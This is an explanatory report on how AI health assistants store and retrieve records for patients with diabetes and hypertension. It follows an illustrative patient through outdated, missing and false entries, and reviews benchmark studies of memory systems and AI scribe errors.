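# Safety and reliability of AI assistants that keep long-term health records for people with diabetes or hypertension

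## What these assistants are and how they store a patient's history

A record-keeping assistant is an AI system that keeps a patient's health history across conversations and uses it in later advice. The history can include diagnoses, medicines, test results, readings from home devices and things the patient has mentioned in passing. When a patient asks whether a new blood sugar reading is worrying, the assistant can consider last year's readings and her current medicines without her having to list them again.

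These assistants reached a mass audience in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT, which links its chatbot to medical records, to users in the United States. In China, Ant Group says its health app Afu has 150 million users. More than 300 million people a week already bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. An assistant that keeps a patient's history is especially useful to people with diabetes or high blood pressure, because their treatment lasts for decades and each decision depends on earlier ones, but errors in that history can also harm them more than most users.

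### Two long illnesses and one patient

An imaginary 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and hypertension (persistently high blood pressure) serves as an example here. Doctors see patients like her every day. She takes metformin and lisinopril, and injects 24 units of insulin glargine every night. The last eGFR on her record, a measure of kidney function, is 52. Her father also has diabetes.

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and over time makes less insulin. High blood sugar and high blood pressure rarely cause day-to-day pain, but over years they damage the eyes, kidneys, heart and blood vessels. Care therefore consists mostly of measuring, adjusting treatment, and measuring again.

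Diabetes treatment relies on two measurements, HbA1c and fasting glucose. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has sugar attached to it. Because red cells live for about three months, HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Many adults with diabetes aim for below 7%. Fasting glucose is the blood sugar before breakfast, which patients can measure at home with a finger prick or a sensor. A common target is 80 to 130 mg/dL. Fasting glucose matters most for her nightly injection of glargine, a basal (long-acting) insulin that works at a fairly steady level through the night and the following day. Too little glargine leaves her blood sugar high in the morning, and too much can make it dangerously low while she sleeps.

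For blood pressure, doctors prefer the average of several days of home readings to a single reading in the clinic, where nervousness can raise it. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure but can also affect kidney function and potassium, so doctors monitor both with blood tests. They track kidney function with the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood that laboratories calculate from a blood test, age and sex. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of around 100, and a value that stays below 60 for three months or more means chronic kidney disease. Doctors also check her eGFR because she takes metformin, which leaves the body through the kidneys. US labelling rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45.

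None of these numbers means much alone. An eGFR of 52 indicates stable kidney function if it was 54 a year ago, but a drop from 75 to 52 needs an explanation and probably a change of treatment. A fasting glucose of 170 could mean that 24 units of insulin is too little or that she ran out last week, and the right response is different in each case. A doctor who has known her for ten years remembers some of this history. A new doctor reads the chart, and an assistant has only what someone has stored.

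### Language models, health records and FHIR

A language model writes the assistant's answers. It is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and it composes replies by making these predictions repeatedly. The model does not change when a patient talks to it. For each reply, the surrounding software gives it the patient's question, the recent conversation, and any stored facts retrieved for that request. The model works only from this text and its training. If the patient's eGFR is not in the text, the reply will not take it into account. The assistant's memory is therefore a set of databases outside the model and a procedure for copying parts of them into each request.

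Much of the data comes from the electronic health record (EHR), which a clinic or hospital holds and its staff write in. The assistant may read it but usually cannot change it. A patient who sees a family doctor in one health system and a kidney specialist in another has two EHRs, which may conflict.

The health industry uses a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) to move records between systems. FHIR breaks a record into small units of fixed types with labelled fields. Her kidney result is sent as an "Observation", with a code for the test, the value 52, the unit, a date and a reference to the patient. Her insulin may be sent as a "MedicationRequest", which records that a clinician ordered the drug and the order's status, such as active or stopped, but not whether she injected it last night. The shared format lets different systems read an entry the same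 way, but it does not ensure that the entry is correct.

An intermediary often connects the hospital to the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the first, limited version of the product in January 2026 connected to US healthcare providers through a company called b.well. b.well describes its service as a FHIR-based platform that cleans and standardises fragmented data and assembles it into a record covering many years. An entry may therefore pass through several companies' software before a language model uses it.

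### From the clinic's record to an answer

Health in ChatGPT is the best documented of the consumer products, and its documentation covers the whole path a patient's data takes, starting with import. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the user opens the Health tab, finds her hospital, signs in to its patient portal and consents. She can also connect Apple Health (the health data store on an iPhone), One Medical (Amazon's chain of clinics) and Function Health. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* also lists Health Connect, the Android equivalent of Apple Health. The import can include anything in the medical record, such as lab results, visit summaries and clinical history, according to an earlier OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health*. Data from a wearable or a fitness app arrives through Apple Health, and only if the app shares it there.

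This step produces the synced record, the assistant's copy of data from clinics, pharmacies, laboratories or devices. The copy can become outdated. For example, a clinic's permission can expire, and the patient then has to reconnect the account.

The next part is the health profile, the assistant's own list of current conditions and medicines. OpenAI's version also includes family history. During setup, the user confirms the items supplied by the synced records, marks those that are no longer current and adds any that are missing. Our patient would see her three medicines and could enter her father's diabetes. She can edit the profile later from a menu, or tell ChatGPT that she has stopped a drug and ask it to update the list. A confirmation then appears on the screen.

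OpenAI states that such updates change only the profile, and that ChatGPT cannot alter a provider's records or write to Apple Health. Suppose a patient stops taking lisinopril because it makes her cough, a common side effect, and tells the assistant. Her profile no longer lists the drug, but her clinic's EHR and the copy of it in the synced record still do, until she tells the clinic and someone there changes the chart. This limit is reasonable, since few hospitals would let a chatbot rewrite their charts, but a patient who sees the confirmation could easily believe that she has told her doctor.

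The third store is conversation memory, which holds facts that the assistant extracts from what the patient says and keeps for later conversations. If she mentions that she eats a snack at bedtime for fear of low blood sugar, the assistant may save that. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post, describes two generations of the method. In the older one, "saved memories" from April 2024, ChatGPT wrote a note during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. The newer one, which OpenAI calls dreaming, runs in the background. It combines information from many past chats into a summary and revises it over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. OpenAI adopted it partly because saved memories tended to become outdated. Such revision is useful for travel plans but riskier for medicines, because the system keeps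 a paraphrase, which can lose the date or the exact dose that the patient gave.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but conversations that use this data can produce them. If a patient discusses her eGFR with ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI's description does not rule out a memory that mentions it. That memory would be separate from the laboratory result.

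The three stores of Health in ChatGPT differ mainly in where their contents come from and in what the patient can do about them:

| Store | Source of its contents | What the patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Synced record | Clinics, Apple Health and other connected accounts | Disconnect the account; OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days |
| Health profile | Entries from synced records, plus whatever she adds | Edit the list on screen or ask for a change in a chat |
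| Conversation memory | Her chats, while memory is on | Correct or delete a memory; deleting the chat alone may leave it in place |

In the last step, the software picks out the history that seems relevant to a request, rather than including years of it every time. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the system searches the history for context when that is likely to improve a response, rather than every time. The system uses connected health data in a similar way, and users can make this more likely by typing "@Health" in the message.

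Stored facts don't help the patient if this step misses them. Suppose she asks which painkiller to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen and related drugs can harm kidneys that already work at an eGFR of 52, and the risk is greater for someone on lisinopril. To answer well, the model needs both her eGFR and the fact that she takes lisinopril, so the software has to recognise that they are relevant even though her question mentions neither kidneys nor blood pressure. She has limited ways to check whether it did. A list called Sources may appear under the reply, but OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor behind the answer, and the summary of her memories can also leave things out.

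OpenAI measured a rise in ChatGPT's factual recall from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and in its long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These scores are for general memory, which OpenAI illustrates with camera equipment and dinner plans, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the system retrieves a drug from the health profile. Still, missing about one item in six would be a poor result for a medicine list, which is a reason to keep medicines in a separate profile that the patient can read line by line.

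Other developers use similar methods. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system summarises past conversations or converts them into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), then feeds them back to the model when a new question arrives. Lin and colleagues argue that developers have reduced long-term support to a storage problem. For clinicians, continuity of care also means returning to unresolved concerns, checking whether the last change of treatment worked, and dropping a plan when the patient's goals have changed. An assistant could hold our patient's eGFR of 52 for two years, quote it accurately whenever she asks, and never suggest a repeat test. The paper offers a design framework rather than a trial, so it does not show that better follow-up makes patients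 healthier, but the distinction between storage and follow-up seems right, and it matters especially in diabetes and hypertension.

### Permissions, deletion and privacy

OpenAI has already changed when ChatGPT asks for permission to use connected health records. At the launch on 23 July, ChatGPT asked by default before using them in a reply, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since 14 September, new Health connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins (connections to outside data and services), according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Under the default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT uses connected data when relevant without asking each time, but still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to someone else. OpenAI says it made the change because over 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip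 the prompts. Users can restore them by selecting "Always ask".

The new default is probably safer for the woman with the sore knee, because the assistant can use her kidney result in its answer even if she doesn't see why it matters. But the assistant no longer regularly reminds her that it is using her record, so she has fewer occasions to wonder whether the record is right.

The records are now also available in ordinary chats. The January version kept health in a separate space, and OpenAI found that more than 70% of its testers' health conversations happened elsewhere in ChatGPT. Those testers' old chats and files are now in a "Health Project". The project's memories stay inside it, and nothing moves automatically to the new Health tab.

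To remove a fact permanently, the patient has to find and delete it in every place that holds it. When she disconnects her clinic, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any of it that appears in her conversations stays there until she deletes them. A saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up and does not delete the source.

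OpenAI says that it does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or to target advertising. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) explains why some people find this promise weak. EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group unrelated to Epic, the hospital records software company. EPIC's senior counsel, Sara Geoghegan, argued in January that records lose the protection of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, once a patient shares them with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. OpenAI's help page is consistent with her first point. It says the consumer product is not intended for organisations that HIPAA covers and directs them to separate versions of ChatGPT.

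The connected records are meant to be the user's own. For questions about someone else's records, OpenAI tells people to use another account, or a separate project with its own files and a memory confined to that project. A woman who has diabetes and also helps her father with his has to remember this each time she opens the app.

### Who supervises the assistant

Products that use the same technology can have very different amounts of medical supervision. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, a June 2026 viewpoint article by Xie, Liu and Liu, distinguishes assistants that patients choose themselves from AI tied to a health system's own records. Patients using an assistant they chose may act on its advice before any professional has seen it. When the AI is tied to a health system's records, the institution has usually set the rules and its clinicians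 work alongside the system. Software that a clinician prescribes to a particular patient is a third kind.

Health in ChatGPT is a consumer assistant. OpenAI says it helps people spend less effort gathering and repeating their details, understand their results better and ask better questions at appointments. It also says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is relevant to whether US law treats it as a medical device.

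Ant Group claims more for Afu, the largest consumer example. In *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), chief executive Han Xinyi describes a health record that updates continuously from devices, test reports and medical records. Han also describes diet and exercise plans for older people that adjust to changes in their blood pressure and blood sugar, and sees the larger benefit as people falling ill less often and less seriously. 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026) gives Ant's September figures of 150 million users and nearly 20 million health consultations a day. Neither figure shows how many users have connected a medical record or whether anyone's blood pressure fell.

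Amazon's Health AI is a clinic-run assistant in the One Medical app. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at launch that the assistant reads each member's full medical record, lab results and current medicines. It explains results, books appointments and helps with prescription renewals. Amazon says this makes care simpler and more personal in a system where each provider sees only part of a patient's health. Conversations do not automatically enter the medical record, but One Medical's clinicians can view them when relevant to care, and the assistant can pass a patient to a clinician by message or video. One Medical has millions of members. Amazon's figure of more than 250 million customers covers all of its health services, not just the assistant.

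Prescription software has a narrower job and is more closely controlled. UpDoc, for example, follows a clinician's orders to guide patients through insulin changes between visits. Such products are attractive because patients don't have to wait for their next appointment to reach a suitable dose.

In practice, these categories can overlap. A One Medical patient can import her clinic's record into ChatGPT, where One Medical's staff do not supervise the advice. Afu is a consumer app, but it has a companion product for doctors, and 紫牛新闻's *AI如何服务患者、医生和医学* (2026) describes a surgeon in Sichuan who has used it to follow several hundred patients after their operations. Conversations with the same product can also differ in risk. Xie and colleagues place general education, lifestyle coaching and preparation for a visit at the low end of the risk scale, and chronic disease management and advice about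 medicines towards the high end, and they note that one session can cover both. Our patient might start a chat by asking for dinner ideas, mention that her sugar was high this morning, and finish by asking whether 24 units of insulin is still enough.

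## Outdated entries: information that was once true

Whether 24 units of insulin is still enough depends on facts that may have changed since the assistant stored them weeks or years ago. An outdated entry was true when someone recorded it but no longer is. A false entry, such as a diagnosis that a clerk typed into the wrong chart, was never true of this patient. A missing entry is a current fact that the assistant does not have.

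Outdated, false and missing entries each call for a different check. An old date is a reason to suspect that an entry is outdated, but dates don't help identify false entries, because a wrong diagnosis may have been recorded last week. To find a missing entry, someone has to ask. Outdated and missing entries also tend to occur together. If a specialist doubles our patient's lisinopril and the change never reaches the assistant, the old dose is outdated and the new one is missing. An empty field would prompt someone to ask about the dose, but her list still shows the old one, so nothing looks wrong.

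### Why facts age at different speeds

Entries in a health record go out of date at different rates. A glucose reading is current for only a few minutes. An insulin dose may change every few days while a doctor adjusts it, then stay the same for a year. An eGFR usually changes slowly over months or years, though a severe illness can lower it within days. Type 2 diabetes seldom goes away, but some people who lose a lot of weight go into remission. Allergies stay on the chart longest, sometimes after the person is no longer allergic. Many people lose a penicillin allergy over a decade or so without anyone removing the entry.

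Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, calls the time for which a value stays current its shelf life, and separates a concept from its value. Our patient's blood pressure always matters to her treatment, but last Tuesday's reading of 138/84 soon won't. Karhade estimates shelf life from two things that past records reveal, namely how often people observe a fact (v) and how much its value changes from one observation to the next (σ):

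τ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

Here τ is the shelf life, and the θ values come from fitting the formula to past records. A genetic result never changes, so it gets a very long shelf life. A blood pressure reading might get hours in intensive care and months in an outpatient clinic.

Many systems apply one forgetting curve to all entries, but a curve steep enough to discount old glucose readings also discounts an old allergy. In Karhade's experiments, which used simulated patients, Wikipedia histories and artificial data, a single curve performed 18 times worse than ignoring age.

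Karhade also found that in nine of ten groups of clinical facts, all except chemotherapy drugs, the longer a value had already lasted, the less likely a new one was to replace it. If that holds for real patients, an entry for a drug someone has taken for eight years is more likely to be current than one for a drug started a few months ago. But these patients were simulated, so the pattern partly reflects how programmers wrote the simulator. The method also treats a value as current until a different one is recorded, so if a patient's kidneys fail between two tests, the old result still looks current. Shelf life can therefore help decide when a new test is due, but it can't show that a value has already changed.

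### The date of an entry and the period it covers

Database designers have long kept two times for each fact: the period when it is true in the world (valid time) and when the database recorded it (transaction time). *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies this distinction to the memory of coding assistants. *SodaMem* (2026), a design for general AI memory, uses three kinds of time: when someone mentioned a fact, when the event occurred, and the period when the fact was valid.

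Suppose our patient mentions on 10 December that her doctor stopped her lisinopril in September. The entry "takes lisinopril" became false in September, but an assistant that stores only the December date will interpret her high blood pressure in October as a sign that lisinopril wasn't working, when she wasn't taking it.

Test results can also reach the assistant late. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate clinical time, when something happened, from available time, when clinicians could see the result. A nurse may draw blood on Monday and the laboratory may report on Wednesday, but if the clinic's permission has expired, the assistant may not import the result until three weeks later. Software that sorts entries by arrival can then list this older result above newer ones. In *MedGraph*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their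 research system. The system picks the latest laboratory value by test date but orders medicine records by arrival, so a late report of an earlier change is treated as the newest record.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new medicine may add to a treatment or replace part of it. A correct start date doesn't show which happened. If a patient was already taking one blood pressure drug and her record shows that a doctor started another, amlodipine, in May, she may now take both drugs or only amlodipine.

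### A kidney result and a medicine list

Suppose our patient's eGFR of 52 is 14 months old, and a kidney specialist in a health system she never connected to the assistant has since measured 28. She asks the assistant whether she can keep taking metformin. It finds the 52, applies the label's limit correctly and tells her she can. But 28 is below the cut-off of 30, which also appears in Salix's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for its extended-release metformin. According to the label text on NDCList, a drug reference site, as kidney function worsens, metformin builds up in the body and raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood.

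The labelling contains a partial safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends an eGFR test at least once a year for everyone on metformin. The fuller label text in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information* advises more frequent tests for patients at risk of kidney problems and a reassessment if the eGFR falls below 45. An assistant could therefore ask for a new test before answering a question about metformin if the latest eGFR is more than a year old. This would catch the problem at 14 months but not at eight, and a woman with diabetes, hypertension and an eGFR of 52 probably needs testing more than once a year.

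Other advice depends on the same number. Taking ibuprofen for her sore knee is more dangerous now that the number is 28. Failing kidneys also clear insulin more slowly, so a dose that suited her when the number was 52 may now be too high, but the entry "24 units" contains nothing about her kidneys.

It is easy to underestimate how quickly a medicine list goes out of date. Suppose a patient takes eight medicines, each with a 15% chance of changing within a year, independently of the others, and nobody updates the list. Each entry has an 85% chance of still being right after a year, so the chance that all eight are right is 0.85⁸, or about 27%. After two years it is about 7%. For our patient's three medicines, the one-year figure is about 61%.

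The 15% is an assumption, and real changes are not independent. A hospital stay can change four medicines at once, while other years bring few changes, so the chance that the whole list is current would be higher than 27% for the same average number of changes. The calculation also leaves out new medicines that are never added to the list, which would lower that chance. Even so, a list can be mostly right but seldom entirely right. With a check every three months, a list of eight medicines would still be fully current at the end of each quarter about 72% of the time, on the same assumptions.

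### LEMMA-Bench: outdated evidence in hospital records

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often AI systems use outdated facts. It introduces LEMMA-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built from the de-identified records of 91 hospital patients. The records cover 5.8 years on average, with about 13 admissions and 2,125 laboratory measurements per patient. The 188 multiple-choice questions ask for a single fact, a combination of values from different dates, or a judgement that draws on several medical specialties.

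The researchers tested eight existing methods with the same language model and sorted their errors into outdated evidence, evidence the system missed, and fabrication:

| System | What the model receives | Accuracy | Share of errors due to outdated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The whole record in date order | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| RAG | Passages that resemble the question | 48.9% | 53.6% |
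| Zep | The 20 facts that best match the question | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| MemGPT | The most recent facts and a summary of the rest | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Mem0 | Facts chosen for relevance and recency | 38.1% | 59.9% |
| MDAgents | The whole record, with extra AI "experts" for harder questions | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| Med-SRAF | Separate parts of the record for each specialty | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| ClinicalAgents | The whole record, read twice, with a chance to revise the answer | 91.5% | 57.2% |

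In the last column, MDAgents has the highest share of errors caused by outdated evidence. But it makes few errors overall, so outdated evidence makes roughly 11% of its answers wrong, compared with about 16% for long context and about 37% for Mem0.

One question was about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The right answer was 38.6 seconds. Long context, Mem0 and Zep all returned 102.8 seconds, a real result from earlier in the same hospital stay. A doctor who took this result as current might reduce the dose of a blood thinner that the patient still needed. The number looks plausible, and a doctor who checked the chart would find it there.

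The scores for Zep, MemGPT and Mem0 are weak evidence about the actual products, because Chan and colleagues rebuilt each one as a simple rule for choosing at most 20 entries. The real Zep tracks when facts stop being valid, which is the ability needed to handle outdated entries, but the rebuilt version only ranks facts by how well they match the question.

### MedCache's remedy and its gain

MedCache, the researchers' own system, turns each item in the record into a fact with a value, a unit, a source, the time of the event, the time the result became available, and the period for which the fact is valid. When a question arrives, the software selects the facts that apply at that time and gives them to the model. It keeps a limited series of earlier values where the trend matters, as with kidney function. It also groups facts by medical specialty, and a small trained classifier chooses which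 groups to search.

MedCache answered 93.6% of the 188 questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for ClinicalAgents, the best existing system. The difference is about four questions, well within the margin of error. MedCache more clearly reduced the amount of text given to the model, to about 8,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question from 31,500 with ClinicalAgents.

Switching off the step that checks validity gives a better measure of its effect. In a separate run, MedCache scored 92.0% with the check and 84.0% without it. On questions that combine values from different dates, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. Switching off the specialty classifier had a larger effect, lowering the overall score to 76.6%, so on this test finding the right part of the record mattered at least as much as checking validity.

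The researchers also added up to 20 old laboratory values and 100 irrelevant facts to a set of questions. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 70.8%, while that of a model reading the full record dropped from 41.7% to 33.3%. But on two other sets of questions, about ordinary clinical notes, reading the full notes gave 76.0% and 82.5%, compared with 63.2% and 44.0% for MedCache. Filtering seems to improve accuracy when a record holds many versions of the same measurement, and to reduce it when it doesn't.

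### MedMemoryBench: accuracy as memory grows

*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a year of chats with an assistant than a hospital database is. It has 20 simulated patients with chronic diseases, each with about 100 consultations over a simulated year. AI agents played patient and doctor, and medical professionals checked the results. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the company behind Afu, and they report that performance in their own health service becomes unstable as stored entries accumulate.

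In this test, the system receives the consultations in order and, after every ten, answers questions from what it has stored so far. Some of the 1,939 questions are about when an event happened or the patient's latest state, and others require reasoning across several visits. Most other memory tests present the whole history before any questions.

In a second version, the researchers mixed in about 200 extra sessions per patient, some on general health questions, such as how to avoid flu, and others about relatives. With GPT-5.1 as the model, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 38.8% for long context. It also fell from 51.2% to 41.6% for Letta, which always keeps its most important facts in the model's context, and from 44.8% to 29.3% for A-Mem, which links its stored notes to one another.

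No method's average rose, but some barely changed. Plain embedding retrieval, which fetches the passages most similar to the question, fell from 42.2% to 40.8%, and from 40.3% to 40.0% with a different model, Qwen3-235B. With GPT-5.1, its score on questions about the patient's latest state rose from 55% to 65%, and Mem0 and ReMem improved by smaller amounts. The benchmark has only 195 questions of that type, so some of the improvement could be chance.

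The 13-point drop for long context is partly due to the limit on the model's input. The researchers capped it at 128,000 tokens, and an average consultation takes up about 10,000, so even the clean history no longer fitted after a dozen or so consultations. The extra sessions must have displaced relevant ones, so the drop reflects missing information as well as distraction.

Later questions may also be harder than early ones. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues repeated 105 early questions from the same benchmark after the full history had accumulated. Embedding retrieval, Mem0 and another system, MemOS, all did significantly worse the second time, although the correct answers had not changed. MedGraph's small drop was not significant. These results are better evidence that a growing history itself worsens performance, at least in some designs.

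Outdated facts play a smaller part here than in LEMMA-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute about 20% of the failures they analysed to using the wrong version of a fact, and about 40% to not retrieving the needed fact at all. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 150 wrong answers, 24 contained outdated or unclear states, and far more contained other people's health information. The difference probably comes from the records. When a patient has thousands of laboratory values, almost every current value has an older version next to it. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces this kind of record, but a medicine list does not.

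### Which models these tests used

Chan and colleagues used two fairly small open models, Qwen 3.6-35B and Mistral-24B. MedMemoryBench's main results come from GPT-5.1. None of these was among the strongest models by December 2026, so the percentages above may differ from the error rates of current products.

The finding that a full history confuses a model may apply mainly to weak models. Haghifam and colleagues built a memory that moves superseded facts from an active store to a history store, and compared it with giving the model as much of the raw record as would fit. On questions from MedMemoryBench, a small model scored 37.4% with the organised memory and 30.5% with the raw record. GPT-5 did better with the raw record, scoring 63.2% compared with 52.9%, even though two-thirds of those records were too long to fit and lost their oldest part. GPT-5 also did better with the raw record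 on two of three other clinical tests.

Ding and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on 40 real hospital histories. At each of 240 decision points, the model had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next steps. Scores rose with correct items and fell with wrong ones. The median was 48.4% for evidence, 17.7% for the patient's state and 11.8% for next steps. Three physicians who did 50 of the same tasks beat the models' average by 13 points on state and 19 on next steps. The physicians' lead was only moderate, so strict marking must explain some of the low scores, but the drop from evidence to state and next steps is still informative. Stronger models will probably return fewer superseded clotting times, but revising everything that follows from a new result looks like a harder problem.

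### Does keeping more history make advice safer?

The case for keeping everything rests on four assumptions: good advice depends on the past, an assistant that keeps more is more likely to have the fact that matters, it will bring up that fact when it is relevant, and it will use the current version. If all four are true, keeping everything leads to safer advice.

There is good evidence that advice depends on the past. In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026), an agent with a filtered long-term memory outperformed one with no memory over 90 simulated days for 20 users. When Haghifam and colleagues withheld superseded facts from GPT-5, its score on one set of hospital questions dropped from 85.3 to 53.5. Withholding them made almost no difference on two other sets, so the benefit of keeping such facts depends on what people ask. The benefit would be large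 for our patient, because an assistant that overwrote her old eGFR could not show her doctor how fast her kidneys were failing.

Keeping more information also makes it more likely that the assistant has the fact it needs, if it keeps the original records. This is less certain for conversation memory, which keeps only what the software extracts. Zhang and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the sampled failures of existing systems to facts that the memory had never stored, had stored incompletely or in a form that was hard to find, or had not linked to any person.

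Retrieval is less reliable, and it gets worse as the record grows. One fix is to show the model a short list of critical facts with every question. MedGraph does this with allergies, drug interactions and similar warnings, and the model lacked a needed safety fact in 1.1% of the relevant questions, compared with 38% to 81% for the other systems. However, MedGraph never removes such a fact, so an allergy that a doctor has ruled out stays on the list. Keeping an outdated warning is usually less harmful than missing a real one, though it can deny someone the best drug. A permanent list also doesn't guarantee good answers. Letta, which has one, got 27 of 87 safety-critical questions in MedMemoryBench wrong.

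The weakest assumption is that the assistant will use the current version. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with knee pain who takes perindopril, a drug of the same type as lisinopril, and asks about a painkiller. The memory system LightMem retrieved entries about the patient's past use of ibuprofen and a doctor's order to stop it, with nothing to show which was current. The model answered that a single 200 mg dose was acceptable if the pain was very bad.

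The wording of a question also affects whether an assistant notices that a fact is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier fact without contradicting it outright. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 92% of the simpler changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but objected only 30% of the time when the question assumed that it did. Where the change affected the old fact indirectly, as failing kidneys affect an insulin dose, the figures were 69% and 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% over all the tests, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Patients do ask questions that assume an old fact, such as "since my kidneys are fine, can I take ibuprofen?", although the questions in the study were not medical.

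Marking old facts as outdated as soon as new ones arrive helped in Chao and colleagues' own test, where their prototype raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But when Haghifam and colleagues ran the same prototype with GPT-5 on four clinical tests, it ranked last of eight memory systems on all four. Haghifam and colleagues' own system caught 53.9% of the cases in which one fact had replaced another, with a false-archival rate of 7.6%. A false archival could remove a drug our patient still takes from her current list, which is as dangerous as leaving on a drug she has stopped.

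None of these studies measured whether anyone's health improved, so they can't show which approach is better for patients. Their results support keeping old values rather than deleting them, provided the assistant doesn't present them as current. For our patient, that means storing both 52 and 28 with the dates of the blood tests, using the newer one as her present kidney function, and asking for another test once that result is too old for the decision at hand. If the 28 is in a hospital system she never connected, the assistant can learn of it only by asking her whether anyone has tested her kidneys since.

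## False entries: how errors get in, persist and are corrected

False entries are harder to find than missing results, because nothing in the record prompts anyone to question them. Asking a patient whether her kidneys have been tested recently can turn up a missing result. A mistyped eGFR stops mattering when the laboratory reports the next one, but a false diagnosis or allergy isn't routinely replaced in this way. Doctors don't retest patients every year to check a recorded penicillin allergy, for example. Such errors can last for decades, and an assistant that keeps everything will preserve them.

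### Errors that start in the clinic

Some false entries are in the chart before any assistant reads it. For example, a doctor may order a scan to rule out heart failure and leave "heart failure" on the list of diagnoses after a normal result. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients of three US health systems. Of the roughly 23,000 respondents who had read at least one of their visit notes, 21% reported a mistake, and two in five of those who reported one considered it serious. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and those who had found an error may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

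Medicine lists are often wrong as well. In *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission*, Cornish, Knowles and colleagues (2005) took careful medication histories from 151 newly admitted patients and compared them with what the hospital's doctors had ordered. They found at least one unintended difference for 54% of patients, most often a regular medicine the doctors had left out. About 39% of the differences could have caused moderate or severe discomfort or made the patient's condition worse. The study is two decades old and included only people on at least four medicines, so it is a rough guide to today's lists.

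Clinicians then copy errors into new notes, because starting from the text of the last note saves time. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that about half the text in more than 100 million notes at one US health system duplicated earlier notes. If a doctor wrongly recorded a heart attack in 2019, colleagues may have repeated it in a dozen notes by now, each with a new date and signature. An assistant that imports those notes receives a dozen statements that all come from the same mistaken entry.

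### AI-written notes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot of one at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The 31 physicians in the pilot used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. Another contained an incorrect instruction for the patient to continue the current dose of metformin.

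Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. One AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched the notes for possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements, which left 618 possible errors. In one note, a remembered HbA1c of about 7.7% was recorded as 7.0%, which for many patients is the difference between needing more treatment and being almost on target. In another, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

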